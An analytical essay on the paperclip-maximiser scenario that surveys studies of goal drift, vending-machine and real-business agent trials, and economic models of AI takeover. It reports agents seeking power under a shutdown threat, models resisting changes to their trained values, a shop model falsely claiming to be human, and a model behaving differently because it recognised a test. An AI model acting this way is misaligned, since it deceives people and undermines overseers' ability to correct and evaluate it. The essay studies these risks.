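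The set-up also strongly encourages this behaviour. The prompt makes money the only goal, and in at least one series of Arena tests it included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on one of Anthropic's model reports. With that threat, the experimenters gave the agents a reason to protect themselves. The models also behave so differently under similar instructions that the goal alone can't explain their conduct. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same aim and vending machine, but only one of them was seen seeking power.

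### Keeping to a goal through long work

The maximiser never stops pursuing paperclips. As a language model works on a long task, however, it rereads its instructions, its past actions and whatever other people have sent it, and any of these can divert it from its goal. Researchers call this goal drift.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models an explicit goal and then exposed them to pressure towards a different one. Four models managed a simulated investment fund and were told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in it. News stories and client emails favoured the other goal but never instructed the models to switch. The drift score measures how far the share of money a model put into stocks that suited its assigned goal fell below the share it put there without this pressure. A drop from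 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

When models were given a plain prompt with profit as the goal, their drift scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so some had almost given up on profit. With emissions as the goal, the range was 0.25 to 0.37. The drift nearly vanished when Arike and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt, telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one completely. At least with these models, a user could get single-minded behaviour by asking for it.

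Researchers also tested whether a means can turn into an end. The model had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to that original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64.

Two further tests suggest that models such as GPT-4o mini were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, whatever it was, rather than that they had come to value money. The models drifted much less when the researchers replaced the whole money-making phase with one long message of filler. When the researchers kept the phase but replaced the model's own replies with random gibberish, drift increased with the number of gibberish replies. The evidence is only suggestive, as most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

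Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others, using the more emphatic kind of prompt. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters before a newer model took over the fund, with access to the full record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. In some of the harder versions, models identified the right goal and invested all their new money accordingly, but never sold the old stocks.

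In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the prompt after 15 quarters to change the goal from profit to emissions. Both Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on making profits. An agent that foresaw what a new goal would do and objected to it, as in Bostrom's argument, would act this way, but so would a model that just continued its own record. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting mostly switched without trouble, which points to habit rather than goal preservation.

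All these goals came from a prompt, and a model might hold a goal it acquired in training quite differently. Arike and colleagues cite experiments in which some models, without being told to, acted to keep training from changing their values. This is closer to Bostrom's prediction than anything in the trading tests, and it shows that a system with no explicit utility function can protect its existing values. It is much less clear how often models would do this outside an experiment, and for which values.

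A model that drifts from its goal within a few dozen steps could not carry out a long deception, as Menon and colleagues point out, so reducing drift removes an obstacle to bad plans as well as good ones. Drift was still an unsolved problem in late 2026. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch in real time because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable.

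#### Shops

Running a business tests the same ability over many more steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the first version of the vending simulation, gave each model five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. But Claude's worst run made no sales and ended with $476, less than it started with.

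In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine with goods that had not yet arrived. When that failed, it declared the business closed, and when the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model had some runs that broke down in a similar way, and they rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with the model's memory filling up, and they could come after months of simulated time in which the agent had done well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, contrasts this pattern with the simpler picture in which small errors accumulate at a steady rate.

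By September 2026 the leading models were far steadier. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists GPT-6 Astra first with an average of $15,515, plus or minus about $1,100, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. This second version of the test includes dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries, so its figures aren't comparable with those from 2025. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the top score.

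Real customers have been harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which a version of Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shopkeeper lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, as Anthropic later recounted. For the second phase, the company changed the model and gave the shopkeeper an AI boss called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reported that discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, and the shop moved towards profit, although the boss was a mixed success.

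The tungsten cubes fit what Arike and colleagues noticed in the trading tests, where appeals to a model's helpfulness influenced it more than blunt demands did. A paperclip maximiser that gave away its stock in response to such appeals would not get far in turning the Earth into paperclips.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the most recent trial, which used some of the strongest models available. Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each set up five real businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. *Make Me a Million-Bench*, by Andon Labs, lists one business that sold funeral programmes, took two orders and lost $503.

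Seventy-seven hours is very little time to judge a business, because the owner pays for advertising before customers arrive. The ranking also rewards caution, since an agent that cared only about profit and foresaw the three days' results would have kept its $1,000 and done nothing.

A new difficulty is that strong models may recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model wrote that it remembered the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. If a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested, its caution and politeness are weak evidence of what it would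 do in a real shop.

#### Wrong goals and random errors

An agent can fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The paperclip maximiser is an extreme case of the first, since it pursues paperclips every time the story is told. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of failure contributes to models' mistakes.

They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

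error = bias² + variance

A model's error is entirely bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, but includes variance if its answers scatter. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "incoherence", so 0 means all the mistakes are consistent and 1 means none are. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety.

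The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This was also true across attempts at the same question, so it wasn't just because harder questions take longer. Model size made less difference. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no better or somewhat worse on the hardest, though those results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

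I think that conclusion needs some care, because incoherence is variance as a share of total error. If one model has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 10, and a better one has 1 and 4, the better model has less of both kinds of error, but its incoherence is 80 per cent rather than 50. It would still be more dependable for almost any purpose, including a harmful one.

The questions also had agreed right answers, and the researchers believe that training had aimed at those answers. They say the results would be different if the training objective were badly specified. As models improve, variance shrinks, and so does the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded. Improvement does not close the gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted, which is the gap the factory owner's mistake creates.

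The results are stronger evidence against the version of the story in which an AI learns the wrong goal. In a small artificial test, researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger models learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it consistently. If that carries over to real systems, and it may not, a model would tend to learn roughly the right goal before it could reliably pursue any goal. Averaging several attempts made the answers more consistent, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

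### Overshooting a goal that has a limit

Capping the number of paperclips helps only if the AI detects when it has enough. Living things do this constantly. A body, for example, keeps its temperature within a narrow range, and too much warmth is as bad as too little.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could manage something similar. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials of 100 steps on each of four tasks:

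- keep one reading near a target while it fluctuates at random
- keep two separate readings near their targets
- harvest a resource without stopping it from growing back
- divide a harvest between two resources, each of which adds less the more the model already has

After every step the model saw the new figures and a reward, which fell if it overshot or let things get out of balance.

Both models could generally hold one reading steady. They did less well at harvesting a resource, where one took too much and the other too little, but neither used it up. They ran into trouble when they had two goals at once. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had let a reading climb to about 300 above its target by step 30. It then added 15, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the dose with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the reading was nearly 11,000 too high.

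Dividing a harvest between two resources produced a similar collapse. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by splitting ten units a step fairly evenly, but by step 11 it was putting all ten into the first resource, and it still was at step 100. It ended with 1,076 units of one resource and 154 of the other. A hint about the need for balance helped considerably, though GPT-4o mini still ended one trial with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

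In many trials the model behaved sensibly for a while before failing, and once it had failed it usually did not recover. Some trials went well throughout. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of the failures but no failure rate. They suspect that language models appear to balance several limited goals but have an underlying bias towards maximising a single unlimited one.

The rewards don't fit that reading well, because every extra dose lowered GPT-4o mini's reward, and an agent maximising its reward would have stopped. The behaviour looks to me more like the copying in the trading tests, since 15, 20, 25 is an easy series to continue. The researchers list this "self-imitation" as one possible explanation. Another is that training adds a model's objectives together linearly, which would make it natural to put everything into one of them, as with the 100 tonnes of steel. In a forum post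 about the same experiments as *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta leave open whether the models lacked the ability to do better or had picked up a bad tendency.

Whether a machine is maximising or stuck matters a good deal for stopping it, though it may not matter much to somebody living next to the factory. A maximiser would anticipate the engineers' attempts to shut it down and plan around them, whereas a model that is repeating itself has no particular reason to resist.

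Both models in these trials were small and are now old. The vending tests can't show whether newer models overshoot a target, because Vending-Bench sets no upper limit on how much money an agent should make. A better test would give a strong agent a modest target, far more resources than it needs and plenty of time after reaching the target, to see whether it stops or keeps working, as Bostrom's recounting AI would.

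## How far a maximiser depends on the human economy

The agents in the vending tests bought everything they sold and relied on people to deliver it. Bostrom's AI factory manager also depends on people at first. Its wire comes from a steelworks, repair crews keep its electricity on, and its chips come from factories on the other side of the world. The story doesn't explain how the AI stops needing the millions of people who supply it.

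Retellings tend to blur together three ways the AI could fill this gap. It could invent technology that lets it bypass the human economy. It could earn money and buy what it needs until it owns most of the economy. Or it could seize mines, power stations and factories by force, though this would probably destroy much of what it depends on.

### Inventing, buying and seizing

Bostrom's argument relies on new inventions, chiefly molecular manufacturing. A molecular factory could in principle turn common materials into almost anything, including another such factory. Bostrom thinks the technology would also bring very powerful computers, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.

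*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument that began on a blog in 2008, much of it about whether an AI could realistically become independent of the human economy. Yudkowsky imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have used it to take over the world, because a computing industry needs chip factories and nobody had any. He described a factory that can build anything, including copies of itself, as having "swallowed" its supply chain. Sending such a factory back in time with a library of designs might allow its new owner to take over the world.

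The economist Robin Hanson replied that futurists habitually expect too much self-sufficiency. They imagine independent colonies in space, although colonies in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build them. A machine that makes everything would also have to handle its own quality control, waste and errors. Small isolated producers get more capable over time, but producers who trade also improve and stay far ahead. Yudkowsky answered that computers are already self-contained in the way he meant, since a desktop machine does its own hard calculations even though sending them to a distant specialist would cost almost nothing. He agreed that automation would probably spread gradually. Hanson then pointed out that automation alone doesn't make a producer independent, because a factory with no workers can still depend on parts from other factories.

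Bostrom's route depends on how soon an AI could design a tiny factory that makes paperclips and copies itself from simple materials. Living cells show that such copying is possible, but not how soon an AI could design the factory.

In the first stage of *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game Frank Lantz released in 2017, the AI gets what it needs by buying it. The player, as the AI, sells and advertises paperclips, buys machines to make more, plays the stock market and buys out competitors. The AI also gives its human supervisors hundreds of millions in cash to keep them happy. It then releases a fleet of drones that end human control, and money disappears from the game. After that, the AI harvests the Earth directly and later sends self-copying probes into space, until it has turned the universe into about 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips.

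The game correctly shows that the AI needs customers at first and has no use for them later. But the change takes a single click, and the harvesting drones then work immediately without anyone supplying spare parts.

An AI that seized parts of the human economy would have to run them itself. A chip factory is of little use without people who know its machines, or something that can replace them. If the AI attacked before it could replace the people who supply electricity, it could be left without the power to run what it had seized.

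### Money and paperclips

A profit-seeking business stops making paperclips when the next one would cost more to make than it would sell for. The maximiser wants money only to buy inputs such as steel, power and computing, and it would soon reach the limits of the paperclip market. If eight billion people each bought a hundred one-gram paperclips a year, they would buy 800,000 tonnes, or about 0.04 per cent of world steel production. Beyond that, more paperclips would only lower the price.

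The maximiser would want to keep making paperclips even when nobody wanted more, but it couldn't use the unwanted ones to buy steel. It would have to sell something else, perhaps software or medicines, and store the unsold paperclips. As long as it had to buy what it needed, most of its effort might go into things people wanted.

A paperclip maximiser might also make very few paperclips for a long time and look like a machine-tool manufacturer instead. Suppose it owns 1,000 tonnes of machinery that can produce its own weight each year, either as paperclips or as more machinery. If it makes only paperclips, it has 10,000 tonnes of them after ten years. If it makes only machinery for the first nine years, it has 512,000 tonnes of machinery and can make 512,000 tonnes of paperclips in the tenth year alone. Yudkowsky's maximiser doesn't discount the future, so it would build machinery first unless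 it expected somebody to take the machinery away.

### How fast machines could multiply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used ordinary industrial statistics to calculate that machinery could double roughly every year in an economy without human workers. He used the American input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries and record what each buys from every other, such as how much electricity, ore and machining goes into smelting aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. He replaced all the human workers in the model with robots and computer chips, then calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand by reinvesting what it produced.

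In Binder's model, which assumed no new technology, a machine economy doubled about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Multiplying the cost of the robots and chips by ten made little difference, because they were a small part of total output. Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. A machine economy could build its own workers. When growing as fast as possible, it would produce machinery, materials, energy and factories rather than consumer goods, which would suit a patient maximiser.

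Starting from the present economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double even after AI can do all human cognitive work, because there are few robots and few machines for making them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. *The industrial explosion*, another analysis of the same process, describes robot factories that copy themselves about once a year, but only after a stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. During that stage the AI depends on people for nearly all its physical work.

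The world made 1,849.4 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, according to the steel industry's association, worldsteel (2026). That is enough for about 1.85 × 10¹⁵ one-gram paperclips. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and roughly a third of that is iron, enough for about 1.9 × 10²⁷ paperclips. Using up that iron at the 2025 rate of steel production would take about 10¹² years.

If production grows by a fraction g each year, the total after n years is the first year's output multiplied by

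((1 + g)ⁿ − 1)/g.

Setting this equal to 10¹² gives the last column of the table. The middle column covers only the crust, which has about a thousandth of the Earth's iron. Most of the rest is in the core.

| Growth in output | Years to use the crust's iron | Years to use all the iron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 3% a year | 580 | 820 |
| Doubling every two years | 57 | 77 |
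| Doubling every year | 30 | 40 |

Even 3 per cent growth would be high by recent standards. Steel output fell by 2 per cent in 2025, and S&P Global reports a further 0.7 per cent fall in the first half of 2026 among the countries that publish monthly figures. Doubling every two years is closer to what Binder expects from an automated economy that gives up fossil fuels.

The AI would run out of energy long before iron. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and sunlight delivers about 170,000 terawatts to the Earth, about 8,500 times as much. If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would match the sunlight after about 13 years. Using energy ten times as efficiently would delay this by just over three years. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder discusses thermodynamic limits to growth and argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

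Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. If an economy on Earth released as much heat as the planet receives from the Sun, Earth would become far too hot for people while almost all its iron was still in the ground. The 40-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long people would have. They could die as a side effect of the first dozen or so doublings, before the AI used the atoms in their bodies.

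### Doing without people

A maximiser could expand industry rapidly and still be unable to survive without people. Binder considers an economy in which machines do 19 of every 20 tasks and people do the last one. Workers released from the other tasks can move into that one, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good reason to think that a few jobs that still need people would not prevent rapid growth. But if the people doing those jobs died, production would stop, however large the economy had become.

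In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing after a plague had killed every human. It would need to run the power stations, repair its own machines, mine quartz, purify silicon and make new chips. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

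They disagree first about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, a problem that better AI would solve. Lee gives more weight to the limits of their hardware. A human hand has many touch sensors and can heal after a cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He is also wary because he has been too optimistic before. Six years earlier, he had written that small delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't, even though they worked well and needed no breakthrough.

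Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. The industry's workers may never have written down, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from developing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then, because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

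Cotra's answer is most convincing for chip factories, where high demand and a shortage of trained staff make automation valuable. It is less convincing for the thousands of cheap parts those factories also need, because automating the production of any one of them would earn little. She expects general-purpose robots to make these parts, so the dispute again depends on how good the robots will be.

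Lee readily accepts that, a decade or more before robots could do everything, an AI might run a society whose people wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as it told them. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, since people would have to be on site in places such as a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in the crawl space under a house. This AI would have a strong reason to keep people alive, because it would need their manual labour, but it would need very little of their knowledge and have no reason to let them make decisions.

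Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI to drive humanity extinct. This holds for a competent maximiser, because killing its suppliers too early would end paperclip production. But an AI that had a deadline or misjudged its position might act before it was self-sufficient.

Lee and Cotra both allow for a faster route. A superintelligence might direct laboratory work to produce small, self-copying machines, partly biological, and so not need humanoid robots. This is close to Bostrom's molecular manufacturing. Lee suspects it would take decades to develop, and Cotra doesn't think anyone can call it very unlikely.

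### Fnargl and the gold tax

A maximiser that still needed people would have to decide what to do with them. The American blogger Curtis Yarvin addressed a version of this problem with an alien called Fnargl, who wants only gold. Fnargl plans to rule the Earth for a thousand years and then leave with as much gold as he can carry. No weapon can hurt him, and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers.

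Fnargl does best by running a normal economy and taxing it in gold. If he sent everybody to the gold mines, they would have no one to supply their food and shovels, or to design and build the mechanical excavators that would let them dig much faster. He also wants fair courts and predictable taxes, because people work better when they don't expect to die at any moment. He can even allow a free press, since newspapers can't harm him.

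Because Fnargl's reign is long, he has reason to take less than a ruler with a short reign would. Compare a ruler who takes 80 per cent of an economy that never grows with one who takes 20 per cent of an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year. After about 120 years, the second ruler has collected more in total, and his lead then widens every year. Fnargl's incentive to hold back fades as his reign ends. In the last few years he gains nothing from future growth, so he might as well take everything.

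In 2023 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor used Fnargl to explain why people pursuing rather pointless goals so often produce something useful. Number theorists made modern encryption possible while pursuing theorems. Enthusiasm for chess encouraged the development of search algorithms. Bitcoin rewards people for solving puzzles of no interest in themselves, which leads them to build computing hardware that can serve other purposes. A gold-maximiser likewise needs roads, factories and healthy workers, which other people need too.

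Taylor is more doubtful than Yarvin that Fnargl's interests would match ours, because he relies on people for information and they have strong reasons to lie to him. An AI watching through its workers' cameras would be harder to lie to. More importantly, she thinks the benefits depend on the maximiser needing people. A superintelligence that could pursue its goal without them would have a reason to restrict their power, to keep them from competing with it for resources.

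A commenter on Taylor's essay concluded from this that a serious difference in goals can stay hidden until one agent is strong enough to ignore the others, because agents with different goals need many of the same things. People living under Fnargl might reasonably take their good courts as evidence of his good intentions. People might just as reasonably infer good intentions from an AI that ran an excellent steel company for thirty years.

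The argument has a gap even if no work is automated. Fnargl needs a productive population, but not any particular person. He would have no reason to support people who could never work, unless neglecting them upset the taxpayers. Whether a maximiser would trade with people or take what they have is a separate problem, which economists have modelled formally.

### Are corporations already maximisers?

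Several writers have argued that companies are already paperclip maximisers. *Maximizing paper clips* (Loukides, 2019) describes two versions of this argument. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross argued that modern corporations pursue their share price regardless of the harm to people or the environment, and that this might make the planet uninhabitable well before anyone builds a superintelligence. The publisher Tim O'Reilly thought that financial markets were most dangerous when their software was working properly, because it maximised only short-term returns. Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, argued in 2017 that technology entrepreneurs imagine AI consuming the world because that is how they run their businesses.

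The comparison explains more clearly than the original story how great harm can happen without anyone wanting it. A company can do such harm if its managers judge every decision by one number and leave the damage out, and it needs no superhuman intelligence to do so.

But a company earns profits only while somebody will pay for what it sells, so it depends on what people want in a way the maximiser does not. Companies also consist of people, who have other goals, argue with each other, go on strike and talk to journalists. Companies compete with each other and answer to courts. Taylor thinks corporations resemble paperclip maximisers less than Bitcoin does, because people designed company law partly with human values in mind. One of her readers objected that companies can lobby to change that law. They can, but lobbying still requires persuading other people.

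Loukides concludes that learning to control corporations is the best preparation for controlling AI. It would be valuable practice in noticing what a target leaves out, but the usual means of control may not work on an AI. Boycotts work on firms that need customers, strikes on firms that need workers, and fines on firms that need money. A self-sufficient maximiser needs none of these. According to Taylor, people worry about automation partly because companies might come to need them less, and then serve them less. That could happen gradually, without any single AI taking over.

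### One project against the world

Even if an automated economy could grow explosively, one AI might not own it. Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about this. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as a machine in somebody's basement that starts out less capable than a person and soon overpowers everyone. He estimated that its capacity would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, while the machine competed with the rest of the world.

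Hanson thought history made this unlikely. The growth of human capacities had become a hundred or more times faster on three occasions, first when something, perhaps language, set early humans apart, then with farming, and then with industry. Each time, the people who started the change gained less of an advantage. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking land and half through their neighbours copying them. Industry began in a few parts of northern Europe, which grew rich but still needed trade with everyone else. Hanson thought the advantage shrank mainly because information leaked more easily.

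Hanson's more recent example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968 but lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson argued that the team had the right ideas, but that useful tools also require thousands of small improvements from a large community.

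Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the rise of human intelligence. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but take almost no part in the economy, so he argued that a fairly small change in design can matter more than millions of years of accumulated experience. He also rejected Hanson's timetable. He thought it might take some years to bring an AI to a critical point. From there it would have to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach molecular manufacturing, and further growth would follow. A rise lasting two years would be fast enough for his argument. Most AI projects at the time used their own code, so he didn't expect them to share advances as trading nations do.

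Whether a maximiser could outgrow the human economy depends largely on how soon others copy its methods. Suppose one project controls a thousandth of the world's output and doubles its production every year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. It overtakes the rest of the world combined after a little over ten years. If the others copy its methods after two years and then grow as fast, its share stays at just under 0.4 per cent indefinitely.

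By late 2026 neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson looked entirely right. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected one AI to jump far beyond anything else over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Binder describes a decade of very fast progress, with money and chips coming from the wider economy, which looks more like Hanson's picture. Hanson had also stressed that most of what makes a mind powerful is its store of knowledge, and language models did become capable by absorbing human writing. But he expected a new machine to stay far behind partly because that knowledge would be hard to get out of people's heads, and developers can now put a large part of it into a new model in a few months.

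AI's contribution to its own development supports Yudkowsky's view. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But code is only part of research, and explosive growth depends on how much further progress each advance produces. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the test is whether doubling the research effort on algorithms at least doubles the algorithms' quality when the number of chips is fixed. Estimates from past research don't settle this, but there is a good chance that the answer is yes.

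Call the return r, so that doubling the effort multiplies quality by 2ʳ. Better algorithms allow the same chips to do the work of more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms again. An initial doubling therefore grows to

2^(1 + r + r² + …).

If r is 0.7, the gains add up to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, doublings, so growth stops after a roughly tenfold increase. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and growth continues until something else stops it. A moderate change in r can therefore make the difference between a useful boost and the explosion Yudkowsky predicted, and either could happen inside one company.

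Chips and power are harder to keep inside one company. Google designs its own AI chips, but Cotra says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is still the bottleneck in making them, and that it isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two. Binder's estimate that electricity would take four years to double already assumes an investment boom. An AI could become much cleverer on the chips it has, perhaps clever enough to find a way round both limits, but until then it would still depend on chips from Taiwan.

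## Whether the AI would trade with people or take from them

An AI that could seize a steelworks might still do better to buy the steel. A maximiser puts no value on honesty or on who owns what, so it would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips. It would weigh the price of the steel against the cost of weapons, the damage from fighting, and the loss of everything the owners would have made for it in later years.

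### The price of strength

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, discussed the paperclip story in a 2017 post on his blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* He wrote that the story should worry economists because they know how hard it is to make an agent with its own interests serve somebody else's, and because any engineer might one day switch on such an AI.

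*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses a model that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein call the jungle. In most economic models people exchange what they own, but in the jungle an agent can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak can't form coalitions against the strong.

If the AI is the strongest agent and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with everything. The second condition would not hold at first. Paperclips are currently made from metal by machines, so the AI would have no use for a forest until it learned to make them out of wood.

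Gans then assumes that the AI has to use resources to become stronger. In the model, people's strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and together they own one unit of resources, also spread evenly. The AI starts with a strength of 0. If it acquires strength s, it can take s units from the people weaker than itself, but some of this goes towards becoming that strong. The table shows how much it has left for paperclips under two assumptions about how many resources this takes.

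| Strength | Amount taken | Left over if strength costs 0.4s² | Left over if strength costs s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

At the lower price, the AI takes everything, although it spends 40 per cent of the proceeds on strength. At the higher price, it stops at a strength of 0.5. Each extra bit of strength brings in the same amount as the last but costs more, and beyond 0.5 it costs more than it brings in. The AI therefore takes everything from the weaker half of the population and nothing from the stronger half. It would take everything from everyone at any price up to 0.5s².

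For each increase in strength, the AI also has to use up resources it has already taken. If even the first small increase required resources, an AI that owned nothing could never start. Gans remarks that philosophers usually avoid this problem by supposing that the AI persuades people to help it or trades services with them.

The expense of strength alone could therefore limit what even a completely ruthless AI takes. But nobody knows the real price of strength, and a superintelligence might find ways to make it much cheaper. The model also favours the AI by ruling out coalitions. At the higher price, the stronger people still own half of everything, and in the real world they could join together, as they do under a government, and spend some of it on defending the rest.

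### A helper it could not control

For his main result, Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, much as a company hires specialists. He also assumes that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. To overpower people, a paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on a second AI whose goal is power.

The second AI, a power-seeker, would spend everything it got on becoming more powerful. It would soon be strong enough to take all the paperclip AI's resources, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the power-seeker switched off. It might still build research AIs, because they would have no power to take its resources. They would also refuse to build a power-seeker, since it could take their resources too. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would get all its resources through voluntary trade,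 and that its existence could not make people worse off.

The paperclip AI might try giving its helper a safer goal, such as fetching resources for it. Gans uses a version of Bostrom's recounting argument to reply that the helper could never be certain its maker would need no more power. The helper would therefore keep accumulating power rather than switch itself off, using resources its maker wanted for paperclips.

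This may be enough to deter a cautious AI, but the maximiser in the earlier example would risk its factory for little more than one chance in 10 billion of controlling the planet, so it would switch on the helper if the helper had even that small a chance of staying loyal. In Gans's proof, that chance is zero. If the chance is small but not zero, the maximiser has a reason to refuse only if it expects to find a better way to gain power later.

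Gans acknowledges that the result also fails for a single "integrated" AI that can improve itself and hold itself to its original goal. Such an AI needs no helper, so it can use resources to strengthen itself directly, and it takes everything if doing so requires few enough resources. Gans says his paper can't settle whether an AI could do this, which is the problem of goal preservation again. An AI that had solved that problem could also make copies of itself that shared its goal of making paperclips. It would not face Gans's control problem with those copies, because that problem arises only between agents with different goals.

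Current AI systems look more like the integrated kind than the specialised kind. One language model can learn to plan, persuade and write software without building a separate AI for each task. Gans's result also does not apply to an AI that people themselves build to gain power.

### Stealing, skimming and taxing

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks whether an AI as strong as the pessimists assume would still hold back from taking what people own. In the model, a superintelligence wants zinc for its paperclips, people own the zinc, and the AI gives their welfare no weight. Thompson begins with a government that can punish the AI, then removes people's defences one at a time.

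The threat of punishment protects people from theft only when punishing the AI would cost them less than the theft does. Suppose a load of zinc is worth 30 to the AI if it buys it, 50 if it steals it and goes unpunished, and −20 if it steals it and is punished. The theft would cost people 40. If punishing the AI costs them 25, they will do it, and the AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If punishing it costs 60, they are better off putting up with the theft, so the AI steals. An AI that stole a little at a time might never be worth punishing, because each theft would cost people so little.

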